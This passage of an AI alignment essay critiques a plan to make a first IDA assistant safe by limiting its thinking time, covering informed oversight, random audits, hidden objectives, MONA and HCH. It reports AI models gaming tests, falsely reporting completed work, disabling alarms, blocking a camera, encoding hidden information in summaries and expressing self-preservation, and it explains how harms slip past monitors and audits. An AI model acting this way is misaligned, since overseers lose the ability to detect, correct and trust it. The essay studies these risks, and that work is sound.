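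In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of words. If Gemma 3's largest version took 1,000 latent steps in a row, its opaque depth would rise from 11,662 to roughly 11.7 million. A cap on written tokens would not restrict such a model, because it could think without writing any.

It can be hard to decide whether an intermediate step is readable. DiffusionGemma produces a block of text by improving a whole draft several times, rather than writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret the information passed between drafts, and 1.1 times if they can.

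Outsiders often cannot check the depth of commercial models. Sheffield and colleagues note that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think his statement allows for a two- or threefold increase over the models just before Astra, though the cause of the change is unclear.

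### Many short answers make a long thought

Suppose developers allow each assistant only 1,000 tokens of thought per answer. A person who makes 1,000 calls to copies of that assistant gets up to

1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 tokens

of thought. At about three quarters of a word per token, this is 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to get through it.

The calls can also build on one another. In the rotation puzzle, the person could give each copy the current orientation and one rotation, then pass its answer to the next copy. Each copy applies only one rotation, but 128 copies in a row can solve a list of 128. A chain of thought works similarly, with each forward pass adding a little to what earlier passes wrote. A group of calls can therefore be very capable even when each call is strictly limited, as IDA requires.

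Limiting the thinking time for each answer can preserve points where an overseer can inspect the reasoning. By the measure that Sheffield and colleagues use, assistants that communicate only in text have the same opaque depth as one forward pass, no matter how many there are or how long they work. If their messages are honest and clear, an overseer could find where the reasoning went wrong. The limit keeps the unreadable stretches short, but it doesn't keep the group weak or ensure that anyone reads the messages.

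The same results make distillation harder. He and colleagues conclude that when a task is truly serial, meaning that the number of dependent steps grows with the size of the question, no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens. If the time limit stays the same in every round, the new assistant will eventually fall behind on such tasks. Developers would have to let it think for longer or consult other copies whenever it meets one, so Zhu's restriction on the first assistant probably could not apply throughout the process.

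### A limit that someone can remove

Zhu says that developers can "easily restrict" the knowledgeable system. The restriction is also easy to remove, because limiting reflection time doesn't change what the model has learned. A developer can raise the limit to make a product more useful, and someone who steals the model can ignore it. Even a user with no special access can paste an answer back in and ask the assistant to continue from there. A small model that never learned the same abilities would gain much less from extra thinking time.

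A model's performance under the limit is weak evidence of how it would perform without it. Qwen3-32B scored at most 3% on the rotation puzzle when it had to answer immediately, but solved most four-rotation puzzles when it could write before answering. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the model didn't understand rotations.

Tests can also underestimate what an assistant can do within the limit if they use only one prompt or one kind of fact. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, without any written reasoning. It got 64.7% right when he asked each question once and gave no examples, and 84.7% when he repeated the question five times in the prompt. Claude Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt switched to facts he expected to be better known.

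He and colleagues found a similar gap in training. In an easier version of the rotation puzzle, a shallow circuit can in principle get every answer right, but their small transformers reached only 25% accuracy on long lists without written steps. A low score may mean the task is impossible within the limit, or that nobody has yet found the right prompt or training method. Developers who rely on the limit for safety need the task to be impossible within it, and a test alone usually can't establish that.

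### Does less thinking make an assistant safer?

A limit on thinking time could make an assistant less capable without making it behave better. OpenAI's research suggests that more thinking time can help models resist adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make them misbehave. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers, where an attacker could write almost anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42 or give the right answer plus one. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained hidden instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED".

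These attacks usually worked less often when the models reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against the attacks. They suggest that extra thinking helps a model apply a clear rule to an unfamiliar case. A restricted assistant would lose some of this protection, and an attacker might cut its thinking short, as in the study's "think less" attack.

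Two of its results are less favourable to long reasoning. When attackers asked for harmful information, more thinking often failed to stop them, because they found wordings that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules. In some other cases, attacks at first became more successful as thinking time increased, apparently because the model needed some thought to follow the attacker's instructions. This fits Zhu's idea that an assistant can be too limited to do certain kinds of harm, but the effect applies only at the shortest thinking times.

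Later work found limits to this benefit. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) reports that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, when attackers could not see the reasoning, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that models relying on extra thinking resisted manipulated images less well than models trained specifically against such attacks. Claude gained nothing from longer reasoning when it depended on image descriptions from a second model that the attack had already fooled.

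Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where longer reasoning worsens performance. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and must count the fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

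The DeepSeek result is the weaker evidence. The researchers only ranked five answers to each question by length, so some answers may have been long because the model had become confused. The Opus 4 result is stronger, since accuracy also fell when the researchers raised the thinking budget. However, they built these tasks to expose failures and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic tests.

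Gema and colleagues also asked the models about traits that bear more directly on cooperative behaviour, such as a wish for self-preservation. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed that wish more when it reasoned for longer. The longer reasoning may have made the model's attitude worse, or the short answers may have been trained reflexes and the longer reasoning revealed an attitude the model already had. The second possibility would be a problem for Zhu's plan, because people who trained and tested an assistant only under a tight limit might see only its reflexes. The study measured only what the model wrote about itself, so it doesn't show whether the model would act to protect itself.

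I don't expect a simple rule to fit these results. OpenAI's experiments concern outsiders trying to mislead a model, while most of Gema and colleagues' tests concern honest mistakes. Neither study tests whether an assistant with little thinking time can deceive the person who trains it. But the results show that a developer cannot assume that behaviour gets steadily safer as thinking time shrinks, or that good behaviour at one setting will carry over to another.

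### Less for the overseer to read

If an assistant writes no reasoning, its overseer can judge only its answer. Korbak and colleagues argued in July 2025 that chains of thought offer a chance to catch misbehaviour, partly because "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". An ordinary transformer can carry out a long series of dependent steps only by writing out its reasoning, so a plan that needs many steps should leave some trace in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor.

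Shortening the assistant's reasoning rules out some long plans, but those are the plans most likely to show up in writing. Whatever the assistant can still do in one pass leaves no written reasoning, so the overseer can judge it only by the assistant's later explanations.

A longer chain of thought doesn't necessarily show humans how a model is reasoning either. The proof by He and colleagues that a model needs its chain of thought for some tasks doesn't require the chain to be honest or even readable by humans. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also expect that developers could train a model to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

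Training can also move reasoning out of the text. Some researchers have deliberately taught models to compress several written steps into a single forward pass, and an assistant rewarded for good answers under a tight limit might learn to do the same. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this would not raise the model's opaque depth, because the number of layers stays the same. The assistant would use more of the hidden capacity it already had, and its overseer would see only that its written reasoning had become shorter.

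## Can a limited assistant do harm that its overseer cannot recognise?

Zhu's plan requires the overseer to be able to recognise any harm the assistant does, at least for the first assistant, which one unaided person has to judge. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that an overseer who is smarter than the assistant overall can still miss the one thing that matters about an answer, because the assistant knows it and the overseer doesn't. He named this the *informed oversight* problem. To solve it, developers would have to make sure that the overseer knows everything the assistant knows that is relevant to judging its answer.

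### Missing one fact

In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant writes a critical essay using a large library. The overseer wants original work but has time to look at only a few of the books. If the assistant copies its argument from a book the overseer hasn't opened, the essay may well get a high mark. Being a better critic than the assistant doesn't help the overseer detect the copying, though a worse critic who had read that book would catch it immediately.

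Let U(a) be the true value of an answer *a*. The overseer can't observe U, so the reward has to be an estimate:

r(a) = E[U(a) | what the overseer knows]

Suppose an original essay is worth 7 out of 10 and a copied one is worth 2, but the overseer would rate the copied one 9. Training on the reward r will then favour copying. If the overseer learned where the copied essay's argument came from, it would lower its rating to 2, and the reward would favour original work.

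In Christiano's other example, which has higher stakes, someone asks an AI to protect a computer network and rewards it whenever no attack seems to have happened. The AI can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. The overseer could watch every bit that crosses the network and still not notice. A harmless-looking sequence of bits can cause a great deal of trouble, so the overseer has to understand the bits as well as the AI does.

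An assistant weaker than its overseer can still understand something the overseer doesn't, because it learns regularities from the huge amount of data it is trained on. The overseer could study the same data, but might not find all of those regularities by explicit reasoning.

Zhu's assistant has this advantage from the start, because limiting its reflection time doesn't remove what it learned from Wikipedia, and copying from an obscure article takes hardly any reflection. The limit would help more in the network example if the assistant had to work out for itself how the alarms operate and how to get round them. But it might not need to, because the limit applies to its thinking before each answer, not to the search that training carries out over millions of answers. If developers train it on many small changes to the network and reward those that set off no alarm, they will reinforce a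 change that disables the alarms, whether or not the assistant understands why it works. In that case, even an overseer who knew everything the assistant knew would miss the harm.

The overseer could refuse to reward anything they don't understand. Christiano mainly objects that this would make the AI uncompetitive. He imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. An overseer who always refuses such proposals permanently rules out many things the AI could do. Competitiveness matters much less for Zhu's first assistant, which only has to be good enough to start the process. But the rule is also hard to apply, because every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and others that they don't, so an answer that looks perfectly clear may still be dangerous.

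### Why finding a flaw can be harder than making one

Checking is often easier than doing, and IDA depends on this. *Informed oversight*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives examples where checking is harder than doing.

In one example, the assistant solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in only some of the squares. The overseer wants squares that belong to a complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it has many solutions, and most don't match the squares the assistant chose. In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages. An overseer who can't tell which ones contain messages has to give them all the same score, so the assistant has no reason to leave the messages out.

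The starkest examples use a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard tool in cryptography, is one. Suppose the assistant is asked for a random string of digits, but instead picks a secret number 100 binary digits long, runs it through SHA-256 and hands in the result. This takes a tiny fraction of a second. An overseer who tried every possible secret would need up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) attempts, which would take roughly 40,000 years at a billion billion attempts per second.

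This matters for Christiano's method, which relies on giving the judge more time than the assistant had. A judge with a week has about 10,000 times as long as an assistant with a minute. That is a big advantage when extra thought reveals the flaw, but it is far too small to close a 10³⁰-fold gap.

A language model would struggle to calculate SHA-256 without a tool, so a tightly limited assistant probably couldn't use this trick. Cruder ways of hiding something need less computation. For example, an assistant might have learned in training to choose between "big" and "large" according to a pattern, which it could then follow without thinking about it. An overseer who didn't know the pattern would see ordinary English.

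The overseer can sometimes ask the assistant for help. In the Sudoku example, the overseer can reward the assistant for showing the complete solution. A comment on the Arbital article points out that this doesn't work for the cat pictures. The assistant can prove that a picture contains a hidden message by decoding it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. Most real decisions have arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to get the arguments against an answer from the same assistant that earns a reward when the overseer approves that answer.

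### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) raised a closely related difficulty that he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily check and train for a property X, but they want an output optimised only for X, without a subtle and harmful extra, Y.

Suppose a program solves Rubik's Cubes. Its developers can run it on thousands of scrambled cubes and count its moves. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals. The developers could watch it solve every cube perfectly and learn nothing about the signals. They could add a test for phone signals once somebody had thought of them, but they can't write a test for every possible unwanted behaviour.

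Yudkowsky expects this to slow careful developers down. A team that wants X and doesn't mind what else comes with it can start training with its test for X, but a team that wants X and nothing else has to solve basic research problems first. He thinks difficulties of this kind could easily add two years of work.

An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because its outputs would have only the properties that the person's outputs have. Yudkowsky considers this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach. The safety of an inexact imitation depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would trust a copy that was exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent not to hide phone signals in a program. If the developers knew only that people couldn't tell the copy from a human, they would have no protection against any harmful property that people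 can't detect.

Yudkowsky also doubts that a useful imitation would be weak. He thinks an AI that could faithfully imitate people of somewhat below-average intelligence, each thinking for one day, would be powerful enough to do all sorts of things without its developers noticing. If he is right, an assistant that looks limited because of the role it plays may have much greater underlying abilities, as Zhu's does.

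A tight limit reduces the opportunities for a hidden Y. An assistant that answers narrow questions in one line couldn't write the Rubik's Cube program. A yes-or-no answer can be wrong, but it has no room for a phone signal. Keeping answers short contributes as much to this protection as keeping thinking short, though Zhu mentions only thinking time as an example. A developer who restricts thinking time but lets the assistant submit long programs would lose most of this protection.

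### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He proposed to deal with X-and-only-X in two steps.

The developers would first need a way to tell when an action has been optimised for some undesirable Y. Christiano wants the overseer to be a smarter agent with access to what is going on inside the assistant. For example, the assistant could share its learned parameters with a second model that generates explanations, so that the explanations draw on the same knowledge as the answers. This is informed oversight again, and its difficulty depends on where the knowledge is stored. If the assistant in the library fetches books through a search tool, the overseer can read a log of what it fetched. If it memorised a book during training, there is no log, and developers would need new techniques to find out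 whether the book had influenced the essay.

They would also need to find the situations in which the assistant is especially likely to do harm, prove that there are none, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't. This is necessary because the overseer only judges answers to questions that come up. Imagine a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of a certain enormous number. If one question in a million triggers the bad behaviour, a test with 10,000 random questions has only about a 1% chance of including one. Searching for the trigger is also hard, because constructing it would require factoring the number. Christiano has suggested letting the searcher *describe* a situation, such as one where the model has just seen the factors, and studying how the model would respond to the description.

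Christiano thought both steps were hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He conceded that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed.

This reply does not rely on a limit on reflection time. Christiano does want to start with weak agents, but he asks that they "aren't internally doing problematic optimization". A fairly clever agent could meet this condition, and quite a slow one could fail it. Both steps also need an overseer smarter than the assistant, which Christiano hopes to get from amplification and from the success of earlier rounds, neither of which is available in the first round.

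### What random audits can deter

In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Zhu combines rare, random inspections with severe punishment for any assistant caught acting subversively. Zhu compares this to tax evasion. Someone 99% sure of getting away with it still wouldn't try if the penalty were horrific enough. Zhu also thinks that honest explanations are probably the easiest way for an assistant to earn its reward, since a false account of how it reached an answer will fail a thorough auditor's check of the details.

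A simple model makes the assumptions clear. Let *p* be the probability that the overseer audits an answer, and *d* the chance that an audit recognises the harm. The assistant gains *G* if it gets away with a harmful answer and loses *L* if the overseer catches it. It is caught with probability *p·d*, so the penalty deters it when

*p·d·L* > (1 − *p·d*)·*G*

With *p* = 0.01, *d* = 0.9 and *G* = 1, the chance of being caught is 0.009, so *L* has to exceed 0.991 ÷ 0.009, or about 110.

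| Share of answers audited (*p*) | Chance an audit recognises the harm (*d*) | Chance of being caught | Penalty needed when *G* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 | More than 110 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 | More than 999 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.00001 | More than 99,999 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 | More than 99 |
| Any | 0 | 0 | No penalty is enough |

Developers can make up for rare audits by raising the penalty. A higher penalty doesn't help if the auditor never recognises the harm, because the assistant never receives it. Auditing every answer with a 1% chance of recognising the harm deters about as well as auditing 1% of answers with a 90% chance.

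Zhu refers readers to Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, which makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, a principle that goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In the plagiarism example, the overseer compares the essay with a random selection of books. If the library has a million books and the overseer can check 100 of them, an essay copied from a single book has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught. A penalty about 10,000 times the gain from copying would be enough to deter it.

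This works because the overseer knows that the source must be somewhere in the library. In general, Saunders' method needs a set of possible hints that always includes at least one that would expose the harm. It is much less clear what that set would be for harms nobody has thought of. Saunders considers showing the overseer random parts of the assistant's memory, or random pieces of text, a few of which would happen to explain the deception. But a collection of all possible texts would also include some that could convince the overseer that a safe action was forbidden.

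The simple model also treats *d* as a fixed number, although some harms are much easier to recognise than others. Suppose the penalty is 200. A harmful answer that auditors recognise 90% of the time has an expected payoff of 0.991 − 1.8, or about −0.8, so the assistant learns to avoid it. One that they recognise 0.1% of the time has an expected payoff of almost 1. The audits would then push the assistant towards harms that people are unlikely to recognise. Saunders noticed a milder version of this effect, in which an assistant that isn't sure whether an action is forbidden has a reason to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they were forbidden.

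A penalty large enough to deter obscure harms can also discourage honest assistants from giving valuable answers. Suppose auditors inspect 1% of answers and wrongly condemn one in every 1,000 innocent answers they inspect. With a penalty of 100,000, the average penalty for an innocent answer is 1, which equals the reward for a successful harmful answer. Saunders gives the example of an assistant choosing between an essay on Shakespeare and an essay on an obscure blog post. It might choose the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable, because it could accidentally echo one of the many books on Shakespeare.

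Zhu describes an assistant that knows it may be audited and is deterred by the risk. An assistant with very little time to think may not be able to reason this way, so it would have to learn from the penalties it receives. At a detection rate of 0.009, it would be penalised about once every 111 harmful answers. At 0.00001, it would be penalised about once every 100,000, and might finish training without ever being penalised.

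### Obvious catastrophes and subtle mistakes

Zhu also argues that an assistant can get many details of our values wrong as long as it avoids major catastrophes. Catastrophes such as nuclear wars are "pretty obvious", and people would clearly disapprove of actions that led to them.

This argument has some merit, and Christiano makes a similar point when he says he only needs a model whose failures people can always recover from. Developers can correct ordinary errors by retraining, and the model can stay well away from anything irreversible.

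But the action that leads to an obvious catastrophe may not be obvious itself, and the overseer usually has to judge an answer before its consequences are known. Everyone would recognise the failure of a national power grid as a disaster, but far fewer people would spot the configuration line that was going to cause it. In the network example, the disaster stays hidden even after it happens, because the AI has disabled the alarms. Zhu's reply covers only the easier case, in which the assistant proposes something recognisably terrible.

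Zhu also responds to the worry that subtle mistakes could add up to a catastrophe, noting that people make such mistakes too. An AI, Zhu adds, will probably be more prone than people to some kinds of subtle mistake and less prone to others. On this view, AI mistakes add to a kind of risk that people already live with.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect AI mistakes to be worse in one important respect. They examine plans to have AI agents do alignment research, with each generation of agents helping to show that the next one is safe, as in IDA. They argue that even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work, the result could be a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

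Their main reason is that training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. If an assistant's first 1,000 answers contain 100 errors, and a reviewer would spot 90 of them, training on the reviewer's ratings could eliminate those 90 and leave the other 10. The error rate would fall from 10% to 1%, and the assistant would seem much safer, but the share of errors that the reviewer catches would fall from 90% to zero. In the audit model, *d* therefore falls as training goes on, even if the reviewer is as careful as ever. Human colleagues make subtle mistakes too, but nobody has optimised them nearly as much to get their work past a particular reviewer.

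Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for. An agent might do something a human researcher is unlikely to do, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to fix once somebody points it out, but a reviewer has to think to check the file name. Agents can also produce so much work that people feel pressure to review it quickly.

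People can draw the wrong conclusion from several pieces of work even if each piece is sound. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but it could be close to 20% if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Copies of one assistant share their parameters and training, so an overseer who consults ten copies may get something closer to one opinion than to ten.

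In many fields, people discover such mistakes later and correct them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists believed in it for decades, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Safety researchers don't get the same chance if a mistake leads developers to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers it. We can live with our own subtle mistakes partly because we can usually correct them, so the comparison between people's mistakes and an assistant's is weakest when the correction would come too late.

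Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without an experiment, so they don't measure whether AI errors get past reviewers more often than human ones. They cite evidence that recent models behave worse when tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. They also say that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in the chain of thought or deceive people in obvious ways. That gives some support to Zhu's hope that people can judge an early assistant. But Zhu wants to make the assistant corrigible by rewarding answers that the overseer rates highly, and this kind of training can remove the obvious signs of misbehaviour while leaving the misbehaviour itself.

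### Looking for a hidden objective

The audit model's conclusions all depend on *d*, and an experiment from March 2025 gives some idea of what affects it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it.

The objective was to please reward models, which score answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

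Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained or what was wrong with it. Three of them, which had access to the model's parameters and training data, found the objective. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

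Three successes out of four don't show that *d* is 0.75, because the teams studied only one model with one planted objective, and they were experts who had been asked to look for something concerning. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws that the model exploited, and an objective that arose by accident might not leave such evidence. Still, the result fits Christiano's view that an overseer needs to see inside the assistant. Someone who only reads a restricted assistant's answers is in much the same position as the team that failed.

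The hidden objective also showed up in everyday answers. Adding chocolate to a recipe doesn't take a long chain of reasoning, so a limit on reflection time probably wouldn't have prevented it. In IDA, later assistants could also pick up the habit during distillation.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers might not have to detect every harmful behaviour if training gave the assistant no incentive to learn some of them. In January 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a method, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA).

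In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive later. This lets a model learn plans whose early steps look harmless and pay off only at the end. With MONA, each step earns credit only for its immediate reward and for the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be in future. The overseer can look as far ahead as they like, but the model isn't trained to take steps because they lead to later rewards.

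In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a piece of code, then writes the code, and earns a reward if the code passes. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose the code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training scores the tests by whether the code later passes, so trivial tests average 1 and thorough ones 0.6. Under MONA, the overseer instead scores the tests when the model writes them. If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the model learns to write thorough tests, even if nobody realises that trivial tests are a way to cheat.

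The experiment turned out roughly as this predicts. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to write tests that were too easy, and the one trained with MONA didn't. In another two-step experiment, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's sensitive details, then made a decision based on the summary. With ordinary training, it learned to encode the missing information in the summary, and MONA prevented this. The third experiment was a longer game in which an agent moved boxes on a grid in view of a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera so that it could collect more reward than its designers intended, but with MONA it left the camera alone. The overseer didn't have to detect the cheating in any of these cases.

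MONA's restriction differs from the one on Zhu's assistant. It places no limit on how long a model thinks within a step, but it doesn't reward the model for steering later steps towards an outcome that the overseer hasn't foreseen.

The drawback is that the model can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. A Go model trained this way might never discover a strange opening move that wins the game a hundred moves later, because the overseer would mark the move down when the model played it. Christiano accepts the same limit when he trains assistants on approval, and hopes that amplification will produce an overseer with better foresight. The drawback seems small for a first assistant that only has to answer simple questions.

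MONA also doesn't prevent harms that fit into a single step. The program that solves Rubik's Cubes and sends out phone signals is a single answer, and so is the plagiarised essay. An overseer who doesn't notice what is wrong with these answers will approve them, and training with MONA will reinforce them. If developers count a whole day's work as one step, a long plan can fit inside it.

The overseer's foresight may come from experience. People often approve of an action because similar actions have worked out well before, and Christiano doesn't think an overseer can avoid this reasoning. But suppose an assistant once made a change to the network that happened to disable an alarm, and the following week was quiet. An overseer who remembers that week may approve the same change next time. Training will then reinforce the change, even though the assistant isn't rewarded for later outcomes.

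## Can hard questions be split among assistants that think only briefly?

A tightly limited assistant is a useful starting point only if many of its short efforts can together do the work of a long one. Christiano's method depends on this in every round. In the 2018 experiment, a script could split every puzzle, but nobody can write a script like that for the question of which transit system a city should build.

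### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano has an idealised picture of what unlimited splitting could achieve, which he calls HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as he would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes this as an infinite tree of people in boxes, who pass smaller questions down and get the answers back instantly.

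In *weak HCH*, the copies communicate only through questions and answers. Each copy starts fresh and knows only what is in its question. In *strong HCH*, the copies can also message each other directly and read and write to a shared external memory. Most people use "HCH" for the weak version, but by 2018 Christiano used it for the strong one.

Even a shallow tree can do a lot of work. If each copy works for 15 minutes and asks ten questions, a tree with six levels below Hugh has 1,111,111 people, including Hugh. Together they work for about 278,000 hours, or 139 years of full-time work, while Hugh works for 15 minutes.

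Shared memory matters when a task needs knowledge that nobody in the tree has. Zhu considered how the HCH of someone who doesn't know calculus could design a rocket. Weak HCH would struggle, because each new copy would start without knowing calculus. Strong HCH could build up the mathematics in its shared memory, with the people acting like ants in a colony. Zhu was still somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

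HCH is useful as a rough limit on what IDA could achieve, since it represents everything an overseer could do by delegating to copies. It does not describe the assistants that IDA trains. Zhu explains that the boxes should hold a corrigible assistant, not a person, and that no distilled assistant ever thinks like a tree of copies. IDA most resembles HCH during amplification.

Ought, a research organisation that studied how people can divide up thinking, worked out more practical versions. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes hypothetical workers who have 15 minutes each. One worker can leave notes for the next, or ask others for help. To calculate 351 × 5,019, a worker could ask one colleague for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add the replies.

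This approach fails when the material is too big for anyone to read, such as a list with a million entries. Ought handles this with pointers, which are short labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker can pass a label to a colleague without looking at the data, or open it to see a small part of the contents.

Assistants that each think only briefly can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can, provided they have pointers and can either leave notes or ask subquestions. Each assistant could perform one step of a Turing machine by reading a symbol, looking up a rule, writing a symbol and passing the job on, which takes no more than a few seconds of thought. But somebody has to supply the rules, and the assistants may not know what they are computing.

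### Could anyone prove Fermat's last theorem?

Christiano hopes the group can do more than follow a program. He thinks reasoners above some threshold are *universal*, meaning that they could reach any conclusion if they reflected for long enough. According to Zhu, Christiano thinks chimpanzees fall below this threshold and most humans past some level of intelligence are above it. If the first assistant is above it too, enough copies can make up for its short reflection time.

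Zhu's argument is that difficult insights consist of chains of easier ones. To make this more intuitive, the FAQ asks how long someone with an IQ of 120, who knows only arithmetic, would need to prove Fermat's last theorem. The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Zhu makes four assumptions:

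- Someone with an IQ of 180 could prove it in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic.
- Someone with an IQ of 160 could make as much progress in 100 years as the person with 180 makes in one.
- Someone with an IQ of 140 could match a year of the person with 160 in 100 years.
- Someone with an IQ of 120 could match a year of the person with 140 in 100 years.

The person with an IQ of 120 would then need

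2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The principle doesn't depend much on the exact rates. If each step down took 1,000 years instead of 100, the answer would be 2 trillion years, which is still finite. But if some idea is beyond a person with an IQ of 120, no amount of time is enough. Zhu assumes at each step that the less able person will eventually succeed, which is most of what the argument is supposed to establish.

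Zhu supports the 2,000-year figure by noting that people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But those people had different talents, taught each other and found each other's mistakes. One person thinking alone could repeat the same mistake for 2,000 years, and so could a million copies of that person.

A theorem is also an unusually favourable example. Someone who could only check formal proofs line by line could go through every possible proof in order of length and eventually find one that works. This would take absurdly long but need no insight. No similar procedure can decide whether a transit plan is fair, because nobody can mechanically check the answer.

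Finally, Zhu's thinker lives one continuous life of two billion years. That is about 70 trillion 15-minute shifts, and each worker would have to pick up where the last one stopped. IDA would never run all these shifts, because distillation is supposed to let each new assistant start with much of what earlier groups worked out. That could save a lot of time, but only if the short shifts make progress.

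### Workers who live for one day

Yudkowsky doubts that hard questions can be split among assistants that think only briefly. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he imagines bright workers who each exist for a single day. They start out knowing only arithmetic, and by the end of the day they can understand algebra. He asks how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

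Hessian-free optimisation is a way of training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and it can go faster if the method accounts for how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change. A table called the Hessian holds this information, but for a network with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation uses the information without writing out the table.

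Yudkowsky knew that Hessian-free optimisation was out of date, but picked it because it has no simple metaphor. Someone who doesn't know calculus can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky doesn't think any comparison could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for such a person to use it in a design. Even if there were one, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

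The workers could still succeed by operating a Turing machine that runs a more intelligent program. Yudkowsky compares a worker in this role to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine. He objects that the understanding would then be in the program, so the workers' good intentions would not constrain what it did. Christiano agrees that a system made of well-meaning parts can behave badly.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of a neural network that plays Go a little better the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Its developers train a second network to start where the first one gets to after 100 steps, then run the second for another 200. Without outside information about who won, this method can't improve play beyond that limit. Yudkowsky thinks amplification works only if the system being amplified could already become very smart by thinking for long enough.

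Christiano accepted this and agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't consider it a strong objection, because he thinks people will eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

When Yudkowsky wondered how anyone could convince him otherwise, Christiano answered that they could "actually run the experiment". He wanted to find simple tasks on which the two expected different results, rather than test the Hessian-free example itself, since inventing new algorithms was far beyond machine learning in 2018. He said he would first need to know more precisely what Yudkowsky expected to fail.

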